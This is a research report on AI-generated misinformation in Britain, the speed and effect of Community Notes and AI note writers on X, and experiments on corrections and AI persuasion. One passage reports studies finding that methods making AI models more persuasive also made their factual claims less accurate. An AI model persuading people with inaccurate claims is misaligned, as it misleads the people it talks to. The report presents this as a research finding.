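A claim's popularity is a poor guide to the harm it does, because a widely shared joke may hurt nobody. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster therefore assessed the possible consequences of 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. They included videos, faked audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots, and people had seen them tens of millions of times. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* reports that 94 of the 112 gave a substantially false impression, while the other 18 were wrong only in a narrow respect.

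The assessors then asked whether each item could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss to a scam, or damage to someone's health. They used a model by the Westminster researcher Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who had examined 250 earlier examples of false information, according to CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*. They judged that 46 items (41%) had substantial potential for harm and 66 (59%) had little or none. Most of the possible harms they identified would have affected a large part of society, for instance through political attitudes, rather than one person or group.

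These judgements concern potential harm, including harm that might build up over repeated exposure to similar claims, and do not show that the 46 items hurt anyone. Two videos that Full Fact checked more recently show how much the potential harm can vary. In one, the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who died in 1975, appears to lecture on totalitarianism. According to Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026), the lecture paraphrases her published work, so a viewer who thinks the footage is real may still learn roughly what she thought. In the other, a woman appears to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because the bells disturb Muslims. She was created with AI, according to Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026), but a viewer who believes the video may come to resent Muslims because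 of her demand.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked by October 2026. That share would rise if the checkers became more interested in AI, even if the amount of AI content in circulation stayed the same. The report also says that more people in Britain encounter AI misinformation than ever before. This is probably true, but the report's 112 items cannot show it because they were chosen to illustrate different harms.

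### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI were overblown. They argued that it would matter little if AI made misinformation more plentiful, more convincing or better tailored to its targets, as people feared, because the main limit on misinformation is demand.

Anyone who wanted a conspiracy theory in 2022 could already find more than they had time to read, so a thousand more would mostly go unread. Propagandists didn't need better fakes either, since they could already edit a photograph or put a false caption on a real one, and people who want to believe a claim don't insist on good evidence. Earlier research on political advertising found that tailored messages had small effects, and whoever sends them still has to get people's attention. AI can also help those who produce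 reliable information. Simon and colleagues added that constantly hearing about fakes may lead people to distrust accurate news.

Studies of exposure support the view that most people see little misinformation. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) linked Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that during the 2016 election 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sites. Allen and colleagues (2020) estimated that such sites made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption, counting television as well as the internet. The people who see the most misinformation are often strong partisans who already agree with it, which limits how much it can change their minds.

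The first premise, that false claims were never in short supply, fits the CONVEX data well. Miscaptioning a real photograph costs nothing and was still the most common method in the period to January 2026. But AI-generated posts have increased, with surges around the release of new image and video generators, and AI-made news sites have also multiplied. The number of edited images and videos stayed fairly stable, so AI seems to have added to older methods rather than simply replacing them.

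The premise is less convincing for claims about particular events. Falsehoods were always plentiful, but someone who wanted to show that a railway bridge in Lancaster had collapsed the previous evening had no photograph to miscaption. AI can produce apparent evidence of a specific event within minutes, before anyone has visited the scene. Demand is also not fixed in advance. A video of a woman objecting to church bells can hold the attention of people who weren't looking for one.

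Limited attention is a stronger argument, and figures from X allow a rough check. The 82,076 posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied collected more than 168 billion views. X said in 2024 that it had about 250 million daily users. Over two years, that is roughly one view per user per day. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day would see about one false post with a note rated helpful each day, and an AI-generated one about every eleven days.

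Most falsehoods never get a helpful note, so the true figure must be higher. If unflagged falsehoods drew ten times as many views as flagged ones, about one post in 18 would be false. Exposure is also uneven. If it were as concentrated on X as Grinberg and colleagues found it was for fake news sites, 1% of users would see around 80 flagged falsehoods a day, and the other 99% would see one every five days.

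That concentration may have weakened since 2016. Grinberg and colleagues counted links to known fake news sites and inferred what users saw from the accounts they followed. Their method would have missed an AI-generated video from an ordinary account, and platforms now show people many posts from accounts they do not follow. CONVEX suggests that this change matters for AI content, which attracts likes more than reposts and replies. Platforms use likes to decide what to recommend, so an AI image can reach strangers without anyone reposting it. A proper test of the premise would require data on how many different people see such posts, and no public data set shows this.

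Believability is changing too. Drolsbach and colleagues' data end in January 2025, before the release of video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2. In a 2026 YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), only 3% of people said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was real or AI-generated. The answers measure confidence, not skill, but they give little reason to rely on viewers to spot fakes. In the same poll, 48% said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions such as government and Parliament. Some of that effect may come from warnings about misinformation, as Simon and colleagues feared, and the poll cannot separate the two.

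*Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that harmful posts were less viral than harmless ones in data from the Birdwatch pilot, but this result has not held up well. In the later and much larger sample from Drolsbach and colleagues, posts with medium or high potential for harm received fewer views and likes but more reposts.

Sceptics of personalised persuasion have been largely right so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to what a model knew about each person added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. But in the same experiments, conversations persuaded people considerably more than a written message did, largely because the models supplied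 so many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A false claim in a private conversation leaves no public post for other users to flag, so studies based on Community Notes miss it.

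## How quickly fact-checkers, crowds and AI note writers respond

Professional fact-checkers, volunteers and AI programs all correct false posts, sometimes the same ones. They differ mainly in how long they take and how many claims they can handle.

### Professional fact-checkers

The Duke Reporters' Lab listed about 440 active fact-checking projects worldwide in mid-2025, slightly fewer than the year before. Many have only a handful of staff. Meta was one of their largest funders. From 2016 it paid outside organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, but in January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and have users write notes instead, as X does. Miller and colleagues report that TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar features.

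Professional fact-checking was slow long before Meta withdrew. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research on the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared. By then, the first post had already received nearly all its reposts. But a false story can appear in many posts, so a fact-check that comes too late for the first may still be in time for later ones.

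Volunteers who write Community Notes also rely on fact-checkers' work. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), estimates that one in twenty notes cites a fact-checking source. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, by Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), estimates about a third. If fact-checking organisations shrink, volunteers will have fewer sources to cite.

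Meta's replacement has started slowly. Laprevotte cites a March 2026 report in which the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Meta had published only 6% of the notes its users proposed. The Board also found that the system was still too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to other countries.

### How a Community Note reaches readers

To become a contributor on X, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors begin by rating other people's notes. They can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the final verdicts. Ordinary users can request a note on a post, and X passes popular requests to its most successful writers.

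At first, only contributors can see a new note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula it uses to predict each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous the individual rater is. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software works out this scale from past ratings, and in practice it looks much like the political left and right. The term i_n is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. If only conservatives like a note, the software attributes their ratings to a shared viewpoint, and i_n stays low. X displays the note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n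 is not extreme, and the note passes some further checks.

The software also holds down the score of any note with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that this works roughly as if every note began with nine imaginary ratings of zero:

i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and r is their average after subtracting the effects of generosity and viewpoint. A note with an r of 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40, one with an r of 0.5 needs 36, and one with an r of 0.45 needs 72. This stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also means that a good note may wait for hours because too few people have rated it. Since late 2025 X has used a second model that can display some notes with fewer ratings.

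Laprevotte estimates that X also needs about an hour to process new ratings and briefly hold the note before displaying it. Contributors can keep rating the note, and X can withdraw it if its score falls. X locks the result after two weeks.

### Measured delays

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) studied how notes on X affect reposting. Arora and colleagues report from a later version of this work that the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts had an average repost half-life of 6.25 hours. If reposting kept halving at that rate, only about 13% of it was still to come when the median note appeared. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the same research as finding that, by the time a post had reached its half-life, X had displayed only 13.5% of the notes that raters would eventually find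 helpful.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a somewhat shorter median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. The mean was much longer, at 65.7 hours, probably because contributors sometimes write notes on posts that are already weeks old. The median better represents a typical case, and quoting the mean instead makes the system look about four times slower.

Estimates also differ because researchers measure the delay to different endpoints. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 notes on health claims. The median wait was 10.4 hours for somebody to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict, which could be that the note was unhelpful. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues counted only notes that kept their status until X locked it. Measuring until somebody writes a note therefore gives a much shorter delay than measuring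 until readers can see it.

More recent figures for health posts come from *Better with Experience* (2026), which allows a rough comparison over time.

| Study | Period | What it timed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | Spring 2023 | Post to display | About 23 hours |
| Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues | December 2022 to mid-2024 | Post to display | 18.1 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | Post to first helpful note | 15.3 hours |
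| Wu and colleagues | Up to August 2025 | Health post to first note, then to verdict | 10.4 hours, then 7.2 |
| *Better with Experience* | Published June 2026 | Health post to first note, then to verdict | 6.1–7.1 hours, then 6.4–7.3 |

The delay before a note is displayed seems to have fallen since 2023, but the first three studies cover overlapping periods and selected their notes in different ways. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found an earlier fall in the delay when X opened the programme to more users in late 2022.

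The two health studies are more informative because they measure writing and rating times separately. Between the earlier study and the later one, the wait for a first note fell by at least 30%, while the wait for a verdict barely changed. We would expect this if AI had sped up writing while people still did all the rating. However, the two samples may not be comparable, because Wu and colleagues kept only English-language posts that made a health claim in text, while the later study broke its results down by type of media.

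In Arora and colleagues' data, when a Bluesky post appeared before a matching note on X, the note followed a median of about 12.5 hours later. The corresponding X posts typically waited an hour or two longer for the note. This suggests a delay on X of roughly 14 hours in late May 2026, only slightly less than the 15.3 hours found earlier. None of these studies used the same measure of how long notes take to appear both before and after AI writers arrived, so it is not clear how much time AI writers have saved readers.

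### Replies come first

People often dispute false posts within minutes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, analysed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that Community Notes contributors had fact-checked. They trained software to find replies that disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence. The first such reply came after a median of six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note to be written. Posts had received an average of about 70 such replies by the time a note would typically be written.

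The six-minute figure is probably too low. The software classified about 91% of test comments correctly, and a popular post can draw hundreds of replies within minutes, so one misclassified reply can make the first correction seem earlier than it was. The software also counted attempted corrections whether or not they were right. Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test that counted only replies linking to a fact-checking website. They found these under only 359 of the posts, and about half came before the first note.

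Still, useful objections probably appear in the replies long before most notes are shown. Readers have to scroll to find a reply, whereas X puts a note directly under the post. Much of the delay comes from checking that people with different views accept the correction.

### What a displayed note changes

To estimate what would have happened without a note, Slaughter and colleagues compared each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of posts for which contributors had proposed notes but X had displayed none. They chose the weights so that each blend closely matched the real post's views, reposts, likes and replies over the 12 hours or less before the note appeared. As a check, they treated each note as if it had appeared an hour early and, as expected, found no effect in that hour.

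By their figures, about a quarter of reposts were still to come when the average note appeared. Notes reduced later views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, which implies that about 41% of views were still to come. Notes are therefore less late for people who only read a post than for those who share it. The average post with a note received 2.73 million views, about 1.7 million before the note and 1 million after it. A few very popular posts raise these averages, and one person may account for several views.

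Late notes also reduce the remaining reposts by less. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues' estimates imply that a note cut later reposts by about 68% when it appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post, and by 46% when it appeared after 20 to 24 hours. Their average was 62%, compared with Slaughter and colleagues' 46.1%. The two teams used different methods, but their results are similar for the spring months of 2023 that both studied, when Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues' monthly estimates were between 45.6% and 55.2%.

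Notes also shortened chains of reposts by more than the overall drop in reposting would explain, which suggests that notes deter strangers further down the chain more than the author's own followers. But a very late note may backfire. When notes appeared more than 47 hours after the post, later views were 13.6% higher than expected and replies 27% higher, although reposts and likes still fell. The notes may have drawn attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

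### Notes that never appear

Most proposed notes never reach the public. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them and later withdrew 30.2% of those, so about 7% of the proposed notes appeared and stayed up.

Showing a note publicly can lead to its withdrawal, because many more people then rate it. Raters who share the writer's outlook become more supportive, and those with opposing views become more hostile. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential accounts, where a correction may matter most. Some withdrawals are presumably justified, because a larger group of raters can spot a mistake that the first few missed.

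A low display rate does not by itself mean that good corrections go unseen, because contributors may propose several notes on the same post, and some write notes to argue that no correction is needed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found objections of this kind on about 68% of the posts they studied. Counting posts is more revealing than counting notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that X never displayed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election.

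Elections are a hard case because the software requires agreement between people who disagree about most political questions. This requirement helps explain why the notes that do appear are reliable. A study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. But the requirement also lets determined opponents block a note. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

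### AI note writers

Outside developers can run AI programs that propose notes, but Miller and colleagues explain that X tests each program first. X automatically checks 50 trial notes for broken links, abusive language and opinions. It then sets a daily limit based on the share of the program's notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. If that difference is 10%, the program may submit 50 notes a day, and if it is 20%, 500.

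X also controls which posts each program receives, and has to balance speed against certainty. Its smallest feed contains about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from several users, and the median post is about ten hours old when it enters. The largest feed contains about 24,000 posts a day. The median post enters this feed after three hours, and a tenth enter within nine minutes of being posted. A single hint is enough to include a post, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true. Many of these posts need no correction, so only programs with a good record get access.

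Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer that had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. It wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters across the political spectrum preferred its notes to the 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Among raters in the middle of the spectrum, the advantage was about ten percentage points.

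Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. On posts with both, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes, and early notes have more time to collect ratings. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes again scored higher, but the difference in how many would have been displayed could have been due to chance. The program had its clearest advantage on health claims and conspiracy theories, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. It seems to work best when an authoritative source has already settled the matter.

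X's own program, the Community Writer, is faster because it draws on the larger feeds. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes, and other AI models reject drafts that seem weak or poorly sourced. If a note does badly, the program can delete it after as few as three ratings. In June 2026 the program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time.

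That comparison may understate how fast AI note writers are. If people see a good AI note and decide not to write their own, the post drops out of the comparison. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so volunteers still cover many posts that the AI writers miss.

We estimate that AI added far more notes than it displaced. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, then for every 100 notes X displayed a day a year earlier, the program now supplied about 97 and everyone else about 89. But this means one program built on one company's models now writes about half the notes that readers see, so its blind spots matter much more than any one volunteer's.

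Having people and AI write notes together has worked less well so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written up to early May. The suggestions improved the notes, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, while human notes had 23. Each revision counts as a new note that needs fresh ratings, and only 41% of those who rated the first version came back to rate the second. Even so, about three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so the feature may reach claims that nobody else would cover.

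### The shortage of ratings

Because AI programs now write notes too, the main constraint is the time volunteers have to rate them. According to Arora and colleagues, contributors and AI programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the total number of ratings hardly changed, so ratings per note fell by 35%. A note that would once have received 36 ratings now gets about 23. Under X's main formula, this raises the average score it needs from 0.50 to 0.56, even though its quality is the same.

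Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring model and found 529,847 notes that failed only because their helpfulness score (i_n) was too low. About a third of them would have passed with more ratings like those they already had, but most were not getting them. Among the notes in this group that were at least six months old, 44% had received no further ratings from established contributors after their first day.

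By a rough count, X's note system has little capacity to check posts. In June 2026, about 24,000 posts a day entered X's largest feed for AI note writers. Between November 2025 and August 2026, people and programs wrote about 2,900 notes a day, and X displayed about 310 of them. Many of the 24,000 posts were true or harmless, and some notes concerned posts outside the feed, so these figures do not give the share of misleading posts that received notes. But better writing alone cannot help much when X displays only about one note in ten.

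AI can reduce the number of ratings wasted on weak notes. The Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes using only 22% of all ratings. A rating on one of its notes had a 29% chance of contributing to a note that X displayed, compared with 17% for notes by the top writers. X could also let AI rate notes, but readers would then lose the protection of independent human judgement.

### Reusing notes on repeated claims

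Contributors can reuse notes when a claim reappears. X copies notes between posts that contain the same image or video, and Arora and colleagues tested whether this could also work for claims made in text. Of 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky within the two weeks they examined. Some of the matching posts appeared after a helpful note existed. Of those that appeared earlier, two thirds could have received one within a day.

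The difficulty is deciding whether an old note fits a new post. The researchers built software that narrows the candidates by comparing wording and meaning, and an AI model then makes the final decision. In a trial on new data, 72.6% of the matches were correct, so more than one in four would have put a note on the wrong post. In one example, a post said only that "that guy" was sorry because he had been caught. The model filled in the missing name from a note about a celebrity and matched the note to the post.

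People also find this hard. The two researchers who checked the matches initially disagreed on about a quarter of them, then resolved their differences through discussion. Notes can also become outdated, for example when a court overturns a ruling or a government changes a policy. The software costs about $151 per million posts, so accuracy is a bigger obstacle than money. The software could suggest notes for a person to approve, which should take much less time than writing and rating a new note.

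### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes to display a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of notes that X has displayed before. The rule compares notes on eight measures: the support and opposition from each side of the political scale, the number of raters on each side, and how many of those raters hold strong views. To pass, a note must match or beat at least five previously displayed notes on all eight measures, and no rejected note may match or beat it. It must also have a minimum amount of support and still pass if one more rater strongly opposes it.

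Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule approved 75.4% of the notes that X had displayed and 35,945 that it had not. If X used the rule alongside its current system, it would display 39% more notes. To judge the quality of the added notes, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. About 86% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for all the notes that X displayed.

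The rule would help mainly by correcting more posts, with a smaller gain in speed. It approved notes a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did. With a reposting half-life of 6.25 hours, showing a note at 17.2 hours instead of 18.1 raises the share of reposts still to come from about 13% to 15%.

In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the current system, but only 5.6% with the rule added. The rule also made it easier for five accounts working together to get their chosen notes displayed, raising their success rate from 4.0% to 17.7%. A replay cannot show how people would have reacted to seeing the extra notes. This matters because Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that displaying a note attracts hostile ratings, and about a third of the notes that the rule approved early no longer passed by the time X locked their status.

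### Asking a chatbot

Users who do not want to wait for a note can ask a chatbot. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.7 million fact-checking requests that English-speaking X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. That is roughly 7,000 a day, more than twenty times the number of notes X was displaying each day in 2026. A chatbot can answer within seconds and doesn't need raters to agree, so it avoids both causes of delay in Community Notes.

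Grok's quick answers often differ from professional fact-checkers' ratings. In a sample of 100 posts that professionals had checked, Grok's replies matched their ratings about 55% of the time and Perplexity's about 58%. Fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time, so part of the disagreement arises because the claims are hard to rate. When users asked both chatbots about the same post, one rated it true and the other false in about 14% of cases.

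These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But Grok's replies, which nobody has to approve first, also reach fewer people than notes because they appear in the conversation below the post.

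## Experiments on whether a late correction still changes beliefs

Many people have already read a false post by the time a chatbot or a Community Note corrects it. This delay would matter less if corrections fully undid the effect of a false claim, because those people would be wrong only for a while. Psychologists test whether they do by showing people a false claim, correcting it and then measuring what they believe.

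### Reasoning from a withdrawn claim

In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one retracted that claim. The researchers then asked what could have caused the explosions. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people in such experiments typically still cite flammable chemicals in the closet.

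People go on reasoning from a claim after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. It can occur even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*.

A probable reason is that the correction leaves the fire without a cause, and people prefer a bad explanation to none. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, the corrections that lasted best gave the true details alongside the false ones. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that readers also relied less on a false claim when the retraction repeated it. Retracted claims do not always keep their influence, however. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether a retracted claim continues to damage a person's reputation, and found a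 small effect in one experiment and none in two others.

### How much of the error remains

In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, some of the error usually survives a correction, but estimates of how much differ. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) pooled 52 samples in *Debunking*. False claims moved beliefs by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, and roughly a third of that effect (0.75 to 1.06) remained after a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies and found a much smaller remainder, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also found that corrections worked less well after a delay.

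A third meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracín, drew on 75 studies and found that correcting false claims about science had an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) object in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure mixes two different effects.

Suppose 10% of people who never read about the flammable liquids blame them for the fire, compared with 70% of those who read only the false message and 30% of those who also read the correction. The correction removed 40 of the 60 percentage points that the false message added. Chan and Albarracín counted the part a correction removes as positive and the part that remains as negative, then averaged the two. In this example, the average of +40 and −20 is only +10. A correction that removed half of the false message's effect would score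 zero.

Chan and Albarracín confirm in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) that a score of zero means as much of the error is corrected as persists. They defend the measure by arguing that debunking a misconception means eliminating it, not just weakening it. That is a reasonable definition, but to judge the harm from delay, we need to know how much of the error a correction removes. A score slightly above zero suggests that it removes a little over half.

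### Before, during or after the headline

Gatekeepers and fast fact-checkers try to reach people before or while they read a false claim. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether this is the best time. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, some saw it right after rating the headline, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

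| When the tag appeared | Misjudged headlines a week later, compared with no tag | Belief in false headlines, on a four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other | No clear change |
| During | 8.6% fewer | 0.08 lower |
| After | 25.3% fewer | 0.12 lower |

Brashier and colleagues think the later tag worked as feedback. People remember an answer better if they commit to a guess first. Those who saw the tag before the headline may have paid little attention to the headline, and so not linked the tag to it.

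The advantage of the later tag came largely from true headlines, which people were more likely to believe a week later if they had rated them before learning they were true. For false headlines alone, the difference between seeing the tag with the headline and seeing it afterward could have been due to chance.

The result still suggests that faster is not always better, because an earlier correction may do less for each person who sees it. But the "after" corrections came only a few seconds later, so the experiment does not show that waiting 18 hours helps. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer gap might help, since delayed feedback sometimes improves learning. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding suggests instead that a longer gap makes corrections less effective.

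The researchers also made sure that everybody saw the tag, which platforms cannot do. Based on the figures in the table, a correction that arrives afterwards has to reach about 34% of a headline's readers to help as much as a label that all of them see. On X, about 59% of views come before the average note appears, and most of those viewers have no reason to return to the post. If one in ten of them saw the note, the 25.3% improvement would average out to about 2.5% across all of these early viewers.

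### Fading and backfire

Corrections wear off, but usually not completely. The most detailed figures come from *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, which compared people who saw a false claim, a fact-check, both or neither. Immediately afterwards, those who had seen both rated their belief about 50% lower than those who had seen only the claim. After a delay the gap was about 25%, but those who had seen both still believed the claim slightly less than people who had never seen it, so the correction had fully offset the claim's effect on belief. These results look better than those of the warehouse experiments, perhaps because rating a claim as false is easier than no longer using it in an explanation.

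Partisan claims may be harder to correct for long. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* followed people for two weeks and found that warnings on fake news helped only briefly before political bias returned.

In the broadest test, *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, using fact-checks from local organisations. Reading a fact-check lowered belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Reading the false claim had raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Many participants presumably had an opinion already, so the fact-checks could lower belief by more than the false claims had raised it in the experiment.

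Some researchers used to worry that corrections could backfire. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Wood and Porter then tested 52 political issues on more than 10,000 people and found no correction that backfired. Researchers also worried that a fact-check might make a rumour more familiar, and so more believable, to people who had not heard it. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had seen only the fact-check were no more likely to believe the claim after a delay than people who had seen nothing. Fear of backfire is therefore a poor reason to hold back a correction. A late note may still draw new viewers to an old post, as some on X seem to have done, but this affects how many people see the post rather than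 whether they believe it.

### AI conversations that correct

A short tag contains little evidence and may not address a believer's objections. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could do better. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds using evidence. The others discussed an unrelated topic.

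The conversations with the AI reduced belief by about 20% on average. The effect occurred even in people with deeply held beliefs and was still present two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

*Science*, which published the work, issued an expression of concern in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The revised abstract in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* still gives a reduction in conspiracy beliefs of about 20%, now based on 2,044 people. In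 *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

The evidence an AI presents seems to matter more than the conversation. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The AI was still effective when it wrote half as much, when it announced that it wanted to persuade, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a dialogue. It became much less effective only when it was told to persuade without facts or arguments. The effect also doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found an effect even when participants thought they were talking to a person, and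 *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI. Trust still matters, because an AI persuades people less when they think it is politically biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*).

If corrections depend on evidence, very early ones should be weaker, because little evidence is available yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the shootings by about 7 points out of 100 compared with conversations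 on other topics, and worked better than a list of the known facts.

Measured in standard deviations, the effect was a third to a half as large as in the 2024 experiments on mostly older theories. The comparison is rough because the people and topics differed. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds. An early correction therefore reaches people sooner, but the facts about what happened may not be known until later.

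### AI conversations that persuade

An AI that can persuade people to give up a belief can also persuade them to adopt a new one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

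| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had three weeks' notice of the topics and competed for cash prizes. AI won mainly because it wrote more, about 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

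In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier conversation also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

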